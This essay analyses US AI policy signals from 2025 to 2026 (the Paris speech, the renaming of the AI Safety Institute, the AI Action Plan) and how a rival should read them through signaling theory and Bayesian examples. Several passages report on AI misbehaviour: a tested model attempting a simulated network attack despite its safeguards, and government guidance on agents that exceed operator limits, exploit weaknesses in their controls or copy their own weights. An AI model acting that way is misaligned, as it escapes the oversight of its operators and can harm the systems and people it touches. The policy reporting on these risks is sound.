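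DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means the American model's odds of completing a given task were about 12 times as good. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months before it, so the centre estimated that China was eight months behind. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag had appeared to be about two months. The centre said it had committed to its own benchmarks in advance, which counters the suspicion that it picked ones on which China did badly.

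CAISI also published findings that officials who only wanted propaganda would probably have left out. One didn't help Lutnick's sales pitch. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but it found V4 cheaper than its American comparison on five of seven benchmarks. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI reported that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed harder to hijack than other open Chinese models.

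In July 2026 the centre worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The testers gave the model a foothold in a simulated corporate network with deliberate weaknesses and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. The two institutes wrote that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. On another set of tasks, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder. The tests therefore also documented how much more dangerous the best American models could be if misused.

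### American models, and the end of publication

The centre's agreements with American developers grew after the renaming. By spring 2026 a section of the Commerce Department's website described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May the department deleted the section without explanation, Transformer reported. Two people familiar with the centre said it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

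But its tests had little effect on decisions. Fall's staff seem to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration put export controls on them, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the models could do. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among Trump's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders in which the evaluations counted for little. In the documentation for their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. Still, a government that thought AI was harmless would have little reason to restrict a powerful American model, so the administration seems to have taken the danger seriously while paying little attention to the office that Lutnick had told to measure it.

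On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. The head of the NSA would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Reports followed that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) supported the security work but argued that open findings helped American researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

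The ban was not total, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that recent evaluations no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship, which Trump's own plan had asked them to cover. Khanna (2026) also asked why the department had removed the testing agreements from its website. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

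### A second new name

In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order gave the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

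Within weeks it had publicly returned to the danger that Lutnick's department had left out. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the central definition. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An agent tricked into misbehaving by a hacker doesn't count, because it is following someone's instructions. The agencies advised companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and to guard against agents copying their own model weights.

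The US government's guidance describes loss of human control in practical terms. By the time it was issued, AI companies had disclosed that their models had taken part in real cyberattacks, so the risk could be demonstrated, as it could not be in June 2025. The guidance shows that officials could respond to new evidence, which fits a government that had underestimated the danger better than one that had knowingly gone ahead despite it. The guidance is also voluntary, so it placed no burden on companies that chose not to follow it.

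In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money.

### Label or substance?

MacKenzie's view that the renaming continued the institute's core mission holds up well for the testing. The staff kept testing American models under voluntary agreements, with more companies than before, and worked with Britain as they had always intended. Nextgov's reporters had expected much the same at the time. The tests for biological and chemical dangers matter most here, because a government that thought catastrophe impossible would have no reason to keep them.

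Carvao saw a change of priorities, meaning a change in what the work was for. He thought the government was giving up public accountability and long-term risk mitigation. The new tasks of opposing foreign rules and securing American dominance support his view, as does Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek results. He was right about long-term risk as far as the 2025 announcement goes, but the guidance of October 2026 is a substantial exception. His case looks strongest on accountability, although the main losses came a year after the renaming, when the web page was deleted and publishing was restricted. Those changes may have had more to do with keeping dangerous information from adversaries than with the priorities Lutnick announced.

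The NSA may now be doing more careful work on dangerous models than the old institute could, but with the move to classified testing, a foreign government such as China's cannot confirm it. Beijing can still read Lutnick's complaint about censorship, the reports on "adversary AI" and a budget of $10 million.

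## What does America's AI Action Plan say about the race, and about risk?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute. Its cover has "Winning the Race" above the title. The plan is by far the longest of the year's three signals, and it contains both the most ambitious race language and the most detailed instructions about AI danger.

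Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Dean Ball, who worked in the White House science office, was the main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The 28-page plan has three "pillars": "Accelerate AI Innovation", "Build American AI Infrastructure" and "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security". Each pillar is divided into subjects, and each subject has a short argument followed by a list of recommended actions, many of them assigned to a particular agency. The recommendations have no deadlines or budgets.

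Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One speeds up federal permits for data centres, and another promotes exports of American AI. The third requires AI models used by the government to show "truthfulness and ideological neutrality", according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World (2025). The export order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), gives "continued technological dominance" as one of its purposes. Executive orders direct agencies to act, while the plan only recommends. Trump's launch-day orders covered data-centre construction, exports and his complaint about ideological bias, but not testing or biosecurity. Testing may not have needed an order, since Lutnick had already assigned it to CAISI in June.

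### How the plan describes the race

The introduction says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The three officials compare this race to the space race and call it "imperative" that America and its allies win again.

The comparison with the space race is odd because that race had a finish line both sides could recognise, a landing on the Moon. An ecosystem, meaning roughly all the chips, models, applications and users that depend on a country's technology, can always grow or shrink, so the country with the largest one still has to defend it. In a quotation at the front of the plan, Trump says America must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". American officials would therefore have no event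 by which to judge that the race was over and caution could resume.

The plan's third pillar treats winning the race largely as a matter of exports. It calls for America to sell its hardware, models, software and standards to every country willing to join its "AI alliance", on the grounds that countries unable to buy from America will turn to its rivals. The second pillar is mostly about electricity, data centres and chip factories. The plan does not describe a race to build the first machine that outthinks people. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) criticised it for leaving out artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would surpass them.

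That omission matters to a rival judging whether America is reckless. A government that wants the most customers has good reason to keep its products from causing a disaster, while one that expects the first superintelligence to decide the whole contest might accept a much higher risk of disaster. But the same companies build the models in either case, and a rival may not believe that Washington cares only about market share.

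The introduction refers only to competitors and "malicious actors", without naming an opponent. China appears by name later, in passages on testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, the rapid expansion of China's power grid, and Chinese influence in international bodies. Even the sections on export controls use the terms "adversaries" and "countries of concern". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, published on the legal site Lawfare the day the plan was released, still summarised the policy as an effort to keep American supremacy "in the race with China".

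### What Trump said at the launch

Trump presented the plan in Washington at an event called "Winning the AI Race". He said that America had started the race and "is going to win it", according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders* (2025). GovCIO Media's *Trump AI Orders Call for Speed in Building Infrastructure* reported that he described "a fast-paced competition to build and define this groundbreaking technology" and complained of innovators "strangled with red tape". VOV World quoted him as saying that American policy would now be "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence".

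Taken literally, "whatever it takes" would include accepting a high chance of catastrophe, and it comes closer to expressing recklessness than anything in the plan. But politicians also say it about winning elections and wars. In the transcript published as Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, Trump followed the phrase with ordinary arguments about costs to business. He argued that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from, since China did not make its companies do so, and that one federal standard should replace the rules of 50 states.

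Trump was friendlier toward China than the setting might suggest, saying that America was getting along very well with it and that he respected President Xi Jinping. A few minutes later, he said America was far ahead of China in AI. He also complained about the word "artificial" and said that someone should change the name, a change he ordered fourteen months later.

### The passages that take danger seriously

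The last principle listed in the introduction is a promise to prevent misuse and theft of advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Four later sections add some detail to that promise.

America's AI Action Plan calls for research on interpretability (why a model produces a particular output), control, and robustness (how well a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs). It says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that this makes any particular system's behaviour hard to predict. It proposes including these subjects in the next national research strategy, holding a "hackathon" in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, and launching a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm.

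The plan warns that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and to examine adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. The plan argues that because America leads, the dangers in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess", so American models are worth studying partly to learn what Chinese ones will soon be able to do.

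The biosecurity section warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and verify the customer's identity. The plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that make these checks, and it calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The suppliers would also share data to catch fraudulent or malicious customers.

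Under the plan, agencies would also prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services. NIST, the federal standards agency, would work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams, and the government's cybersecurity playbooks would cover AI. This part of the plan treats such failures mainly as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity.

These passages show that the plan accepts that catastrophe is possible, which rules out the simplest hostile reading of it. Officials who thought catastrophe impossible would not have proposed compulsory DNA screening, a new burden on American laboratories, in a document that otherwise attacks burdens. American groups that worry about AI risk noticed the plan's attention to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found six areas where the plan would "increase oversight and mitigate risks" while keeping America's lead. The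 Federation of American Scientists credited the administration with "forward-looking proposals" on research. By contrast, the headline of Goldman (2025), *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described ethics and safety as "left behind". That description is fair to the plan's emphasis, but it would mislead someone who read only the headline.

### Loss of human control

The plan does not mention loss of human control or discuss AI systems that resist shutdown, deceive their developers, copy themselves or pursue aims their operators did not give them. It does not use the word "catastrophe", and it uses "safety" only in the phrase "safety-critical".

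The plan comes closest to addressing the risk of a model working against its operators when it proposes research on "AI control systems", a term it leaves undefined. AI safety researchers usually use "AI control" to mean methods for preventing harm from a model even if it is working against its operators. The plan may use the term in this sense, but it justifies the research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake". That is an argument about reliability, and it would apply equally to a missile or an aircraft autopilot. The plan calls for checks for hidden misbehaviour only in adversaries' systems, where the suspected cause is a foreign government.

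The plan's phrase "unforeseen risks" could cover loss of control, though Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration had already raised that risk. The plan may not name it because officials thought it unlikely, disliked the vocabulary of the people who warn about it, or thought the research could go ahead without the argument. A foreign reader can't tell from the text which explanation is right. Whatever the drafters believed, the research they proposed would be useful against a system that doesn't follow instructions.

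### Counting the recommendations

In its press release, the White House (2025) counts "over 90" policy actions. The plan has 103 bullet points under "Recommended Policy Actions", with 58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. One, on building national security evaluations, appears twice in identical words. The table sorts all 103 by heading, so that anyone can repeat the count without guessing the motive behind each action.

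| Subject of the headings | Actions |
|---|---|
| Building, using and selling AI faster: deregulation, open models, science and data, government and military use, manufacturing, permits, power, chips, exports | 51 |
| Workers and training | 12 |
| Free speech in AI, and Chinese influence in international bodies | 4 |
| Export controls and similar measures by allies | 7 |
| General security and reliability: evaluation methods, cybersecurity, secure design, protection of data centres and company secrets, deepfakes in court | 16 |
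| Interpretability and control, incident response, frontier testing, biosecurity | 13 |

About half the actions are meant to speed up AI, and about one in eight falls under the four headings on serious danger. Including actions on general security and reliability raises that share to more than a quarter. These shares are approximate because some actions don't match their section's heading. The section on adopting AI, for instance, includes an order to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and the section on frontier testing includes studies of how competitive American AI is. Counting actions also gives a hackathon the same weight as a legal requirement to screen DNA orders. The count is decent evidence of what the drafters focused on, but a poor measure of how much protection the plan would provide.

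Nine of the 13 actions on serious danger name CAISI as the leader, a partner or an office to consult. So the administration's plans for dealing with AI danger depended heavily on one small office.

### What the government had done by late 2026

The White House promised in its release to take the plan's actions "in the coming weeks and months". The government acted most visibly on testing. CAISI's evaluations of American and Chinese models covered much of the testing set out in the plan, and the classified cyber testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 went further than the plan.

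Other recommendations were followed less consistently. CAISI checked Chinese models for propaganda in 2025, as the plan asked, but according to Khanna it had stopped by August 2026. The plan also prioritized recruiting leading AI researchers, which is at odds with the removal of Collin Burns.

The plan recommended that the government revise its own incident response playbooks. The October 2026 guidance on AI agents addressed part of the plan's goals for handling incidents, but it was advice to companies and did not revise those playbooks.

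None of this shows whether DARPA started its research programme, whether the Department of Homeland Security set up the plan's proposed centre for sharing AI threat information, or whether anyone now enforces DNA screening. The recommendations have no deadlines, so an outsider cannot call any of them overdue. DNA screening would be the most informative of these three to check, because it is the only one of the 13 recommendations that would impose a requirement on anyone outside the government.

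### What was new since Biden

The Biden administration had also wanted the United States to lead in AI. The data-centre order that Trump signed with the plan revoked one that Biden had issued six days before leaving office. Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* (2025) gives the title of Biden's order as "Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Many of the plan's proposals were not partisan. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026), preparing for a hearing on the plan, noted that many of the 89 recommendations in an earlier House report agreed with it, including those on AI evaluations. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was among those who released that report.

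The tests also show continuity, because both administrations aimed them at much the same weapons and cyberattacks. Biden's order was already meant to tie federal research money to DNA screening. The Trump plan is stricter on paper because it calls for enforcement.

The government's relationship with the companies changed. Biden had required developers to report to the government, whereas Trump's officials wanted to test in partnership with developers who agreed to it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society contrasted Biden's emphasis on safeguards and coordination across government with a plan that "leans into market-driven approaches". The government kept some leverage as a customer, but the plan uses it against "top-down ideological bias", by having the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of it. The Federation of American Scientists had argued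 that the government should use its purchasing to favour interpretable AI, but the plan has no such rule.

The plan also treats rivals differently from Biden's order, which promised to promote safety principles with other nations, including competitors. The Trump plan offers cooperation to allies and partners, and calls for American diplomats to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies. It does not propose talking to China about any danger from AI, including engineered pathogens, which would threaten both countries. This omission may matter more than the word "race" to a Chinese official wondering whether the United States would match Chinese restraint. China published its own plan for global AI governance three days after the Trump plan was released.

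### Does deregulation help a country win?

The plan argues that America should remove unnecessary rules because private companies do most of the innovating and rules slow them down. It recommends asking businesses which federal regulations hinder AI, repealing those that do so unnecessarily, and reviewing past investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. It would also limit some federal funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective, but says Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws".

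In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that racing this way harms the country that does it. He says a lead gained by dropping safeguards does not last, because AI capabilities spread quickly, while the added danger remains. He also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation, since clear rules can give companies and investors the certainty they need. And he thinks deregulation makes a country less secure, because weak oversight makes it easier for adversaries and terrorists to misuse AI and more likely that someone will deploy a system nobody can control.

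His point about short leads has some support from the American government, since CAISI estimated in May 2026 that China was only about eight months behind. Eight months could still matter a great deal to an army or a company. The claim about innovation depends on which rules are meant. A clear testing standard might well save a company time, but a slow permit for a power line probably would not.

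Defenders of the plan can reply that it does not require a choice between speed and security. A government can approve data centres faster, stop states from writing 50 different sets of rules, and still test models for help with bioweapons. This reply seems right but incomplete. Most of the red tape named in the plan is unrelated to catastrophe, and cutting it would not make a pathogen easier to build, except to the extent that more computing power brings dangerous models sooner. Abiri's argument applies fully only to rules that reduce the danger. The main federal rule of that kind, Biden's reporting requirement, was already gone, and it is unclear from the plan whether a state law requiring safety tests would count as prudent or burdensome.

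The reply is weaker on what happens after a test. The plan tells CAISI to look for dangerous abilities but does not say what anyone should do if it finds one. It also encourages developers to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because such models could become global standards. It does not discuss their misuse, and it leaves the decision to release them "fundamentally up to the developer". If CAISI found that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, nothing in the plan would stop the developer from publishing it, and nobody could recall the copies. The government has other powers, such as the export controls it put on Anthropic's models in 2026.

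## When should a rival believe what officials say about risk?

A Chinese analyst reading the Paris speech, the renaming announcement and the Action Plan would have to decide how much to believe. Governments have reasons to mislead one another, but political scientists and economists have worked out when an observer can still learn from what governments say. Most of their examples concern war and nuclear weapons, but the reasoning also applies to AI.

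### Words, acts and what they cost

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated "signals" from "indices". Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises signals as the statements of intent that an actor can make "on the cheap". Indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. A promise to keep AI safe is a signal in Jervis's sense, while the number of people a government employs to test models is closer to an index. Snyder equates Jervis's signals with what scholars now call cheap talk, and his indices with what they call costly signals.

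Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy for the speaker to make whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an act or commitment that an actor of the opposite type would lose too much by copying.

Cheap talk can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose response affects them both. They found that the sender reports only which part of the possible range the truth lies in. They also showed that the reports are, in a sense, more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

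Suppose, using invented numbers, that the danger from AI is a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An American official knows the value, but a Chinese official does not. The Chinese official wants China's level of caution to match the danger. The American wants it to be 0.1 higher, because Chinese caution helps America keep its lead. If the Chinese official believed any exact figure the American gave, she would exaggerate, so he can't take exact figures at face value.

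She can still truthfully say "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. He responds to "low" with a caution of 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of the rest. If the danger is exactly 0.3, she would like a caution of 0.4, which is halfway between his two responses, so either word suits her equally. She does better with "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and with "high" when it is above, so he can believe her. If she wanted an extra b of caution instead of 0.1, the dividing line would be at 0.5 − 2b. That line reaches zero when b is 0.25, and at that value or higher he learns nothing from what she says about the danger.

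Governments whose interests differ more than this need more than words to convince each other. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their signals credible. They can tie their hands, by making a commitment their own public will punish them for breaking, or sink costs, by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A president could tie his hands by promising voters to block any AI model that failed a bioweapons test, or sink costs by building expensive laboratories to run the tests.

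In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs are, roughly, those that keep coming due after the signal, and reducible costs are those the sender can partly recover later. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when they were low. A testing office's yearly budget resembles an installment cost, so a small budget should do little to persuade anyone.

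An expensive action helps a rival tell a careful government from a reckless one only if just one of them would be willing to take it. A data centre costs billions of dollars, but both governments might want one, so building it does little to tell them apart.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied this idea to states that want to show they can be trusted. His central result is that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. If Washington let Chinese experts help test an American model before its release, for example, it would risk giving away secrets. A careful government might accept that risk in the hope of Chinese restraint in return, while one that intended to race regardless would have little use for that restraint and would probably refuse.

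Offensive realists doubt that this can work because they think states have to assume the worst about each other. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. This is encouraging, but people playing a game in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

### A worked example

The main difficulty for a rival in 2025 was that a careful American government that wanted investment and votes might dismiss AI risk just as a reckless one would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

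Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the US government is reckless and a 0.6 chance that it is careful. He thinks a reckless government would give a dismissive speech with probability 0.9, and a careful one with probability 0.6. The chance that the government is reckless and gives the speech is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance that it is careful and gives the speech is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. These are equal, so hearing the speech raises his estimate of the chance that the government is reckless from 0.4 to 0.5.

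He then learns that the government is still testing AI models for dangerous abilities. He thinks a reckless government has a 0.3 probability of doing this and a careful one 0.8. Multiplying again gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for reckless and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for careful. His probability that the government is reckless is now 0.15 / 0.55, or about 0.27, which is lower than it was before the speech.

The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. If a careful government would also give the speech with probability 0.9, the ratio is one and the analyst's belief stays at 0.4, however shocking the speech sounds. The glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) calls the extreme case a "babbling equilibrium", in which the sender's words do not depend on the sender's type and the receiver ignores them.

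| Evidence | Chance if reckless | Chance if careful | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive speech | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Testing continues after the speech | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Speech, if both types speak alike | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Speech, if careful governments rarely dismiss risk | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Testing, if reckless governments often test too | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

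The last row may be closer to the truth than the second. A reckless government would also want to know what its models can do, if only to use them as weapons, and it could easily afford the American testing centre's small budget. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies senders who can both talk freely and send a second message that carries a penalty if falsified. As that penalty becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to one with cheap talk alone. If Washington could keep a small testing office open for show, the office should not greatly reassure Beijing.

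The speech, the renaming and the plan all came from one administration carrying out one policy, and someone who had heard the speech could have predicted much of what followed. The renaming and the plan should therefore have moved the analyst less than the speech did, except where they contained something he did not expect, such as the plan's proposals on biosecurity. Counting all three as independent evidence with the same ratio would wrongly raise his belief from 0.4 to 0.69.

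The example also leaves out governments that sincerely believe AI is harmless. Suppose the analyst divides his 0.4 equally between a reckless government and a mistaken one, and thinks either would give the speech with probability 0.9. After the speech, he should raise the probability of each from 0.2 to 0.25. The speech doesn't help him tell the two apart, because both were equally likely to give it.

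### One speech, several audiences

Jervis told the Brown Political Review that deterrence during the Cold War was essentially between two actors. He said that with more adversaries and more audiences, including allies, different listeners may interpret the same behaviour differently, and often not in the speaker's favour.

In Paris, Vance was addressing regulators, voters and technology buyers, who all gave a careful government a reason to sound dismissive. The difference between the table's fourth and first rows reflects this. If only Beijing had been listening, a careful official might have dismissed safety with a probability of just 0.2, and the speech would have been alarming. With investors and voters also listening, the probability might be 0.6. A Chinese analyst who forgets the other listeners will therefore overestimate how much he has learned from the speech.

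Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that a message is likely to be misunderstood when the sender and receiver have different concerns and information. In November 1941 Washington warned General Short, the army commander at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action". Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short, who was worried about saboteurs, took it to mean sabotage. Likewise, an official who attacked "AI safety" because he associated it with censorship could sound to a foreign engineer as if he did not care about accidents.

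A domestic audience can also make a statement more credible, because in Fearon's account the public punishes leaders who go back on their word. Vance's promise to oppose "excessive regulation" tied his hands a little, since supporters who liked it could complain if he broke it. But this gives a rival reason to believe only what he promised, which was to oppose certain rules. The government could have quietly spent more on testing for bioweapons without giving his supporters grounds for complaint.

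### Statements against the speaker's interest

People tend to believe a claim more readily when it hurts the person making it. A car dealer who admits that his cars have poor brakes is more believable than one who says they are safe. In the illustrative numbers, a reckless government has a 0.1 chance of giving a cautious speech instead of a dismissive one, and a careful government has a 0.4 chance. An analyst who heard a cautious speech would lower his estimate of the probability that the US government is reckless from 0.4 to about 0.14, a much bigger change than a dismissive speech would cause in the other direction.

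Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, explains how diplomats' words can be informative even when speaking seems to carry no penalty. A threat may damage the whole relationship between two states, not only their dealings on the disputed issue, so a government that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make one. If a government does make the threat, others can infer that it probably cares. Vance risked that kind of damage when he threatened to resist allies' rules for American technology companies, so Europeans had reason to think he meant it. He took no comparable risk when he mocked people who worry about safety, so his mockery is weaker evidence of what he believes.

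The Action Plan admits that people understand frontier AI systems poorly. A rival can give that statement more weight than the plan's boasts about leadership, because the admission is awkward in a document meant to sell American AI to the world.

But the listener has to know the speaker's interests. If Beijing thinks Washington mainly wants to attract investment, an American warning about AI goes against Washington's interest and a dismissal serves it. If Beijing thinks Washington wants to frighten China into slowing down, the reverse is true. The official in the earlier example wanted extra Chinese caution, so she had a reason to exaggerate the danger, and this makes her reassurance more precise than her warning. When she says "low", her listener learns that the danger is between 0 and 0.3, but when she says "high", he learns only that it is between 0.3 and 1.

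### Observers who already assume hostility

Jervis thought the evidence from psychology and history overwhelmingly supported the view that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs. They do so more when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident of their beliefs. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who briefly showed subjects some playing cards with the suits in the wrong colours. The subjects took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and at first sometimes saw them as normal.

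Jervis did not think it was always irrational to interpret new evidence to fit existing beliefs. Someone with good reason to believe that a state is aggressive ought to be suspicious of its moves, and scientists don't drop a well-supported theory because of one odd result. Jervis pointed out that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both fitted ambiguous Nazi actions into their existing views of Hitler, and that Churchill's view was better.

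Bayes' rule helps distinguish a strong prior belief from bias. An analyst who starts out 95 per cent sure that America is reckless and uses the chances in the first two rows of the table will still be about 91 per cent sure after both the speech and the testing. He has weighed the evidence correctly and would need much more of it to change his mind. But if he decides, after learning about the tests, that reckless governments must be just as likely as careful ones to run them, he may be adjusting the chances to protect his conclusion.

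Under the rule, an analyst also cannot count every possible statement as proof of the same thing. In the original example, he has a 0.72 chance of hearing a dismissive speech, which raises his belief to 0.5, and a 0.28 chance of not hearing one, which lowers it to about 0.14. The weighted average of the two results is 0.4, his starting belief. If dismissing danger makes America look more reckless, then not dismissing it must make America look less reckless. Someone who takes Vance's dismissal as a confession, but would also have taken a warning from him as a trick, has learned nothing from the speech, though he may feel that it confirmed his view.

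Jervis listed other errors that could affect how a rival reads the three American signals. Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. Vance, Lutnick and the plan's drafters could seem coordinated from abroad, although Washington could not settle who should run its testing centre. Observers also hold on to their beliefs more easily when unwelcome information arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each piece. The centre published its model evaluations one at a time, which is a poor way to change the mind of someone who expects the worst.

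People also overlook that evidence for their own theory may fit another theory just as well. In 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the ships' course seemed to confirm this, but an invasion fleet would have taken the same course, and Germany did invade. A race for AI exports and a reckless race to build the most powerful system would also look much the same at first, since both need chips, power stations and fewer permit requirements. Jervis advised decision-makers to work out beforehand what evidence would count against their view. An analyst in Beijing might write down how he would expect a careful American government to respond if one of its own models failed a safety test.

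### What leaders and intelligence agencies attend to

Governments may pay little attention to the evidence that theorists consider best. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She compared her theory that observers pay attention selectively with two rational theories, one that they look at costly actions such as signing treaties and the other that they look at military strength.

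Her own theory did best. Political leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders, whose tone of voice and mood they studied. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his view of Soviet intentions, while his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was unmoved by concessions that should have counted as major sacrifices. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter changed his mind drastically, but Secretary of State Cyrus Vance still thought the Soviets were merely opportunists. Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, though Hitler gave up nothing by making them.

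Intelligence agencies judged intentions mostly by counting weapons. Throughout the 1930s, the British Chiefs of Staff inferred German intentions largely from the pace of rearmament, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American estimates of the Soviet Union had a similar bias. Yarhi-Milo notes that the analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then inferring intentions from those estimates.

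If Chinese leaders behave the same way, they might remember a scornful phrase from Paris, or how Trump spoke to Xi in private, better than a technical report on model testing. Their intelligence services might pay more attention to American chips and data centres than to any of these. Leaders could then give too much weight to a speech that was easy to make, and analysts could mistake a large capacity to build AI for a willingness to risk disaster with it.

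This is only a guess about China. All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases concern Western democracies judging non-democratic adversaries, because the records from non-democracies are too poor for the same kind of study. She also did not test whether the observers' conclusions were correct. Some costly actions did change minds, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so costly signals can still influence observers. But her findings suggest that a government sending one should not assume the other side will notice it or agree on what it means.

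### Where the three signals belong

Vance's speech was the weakest of the three as evidence of what officials believed about catastrophe, because a vice president who worried about catastrophe could have given most of the same speech and faced the same consequences. It offended some allies and made it slightly more awkward for the administration to adopt new rules, but those consequences concerned regulation and trade. They also didn't constrain the government much, since it put export controls on powerful American models the next year.

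Renaming the US AI Safety Institute took a little more commitment, because Lutnick also gave the staff new duties, including resisting foreign rules. The new name alone took almost none, and a careful government could make a similar change, as Britain's had. A rival would have learned much more if the US had closed the institute.

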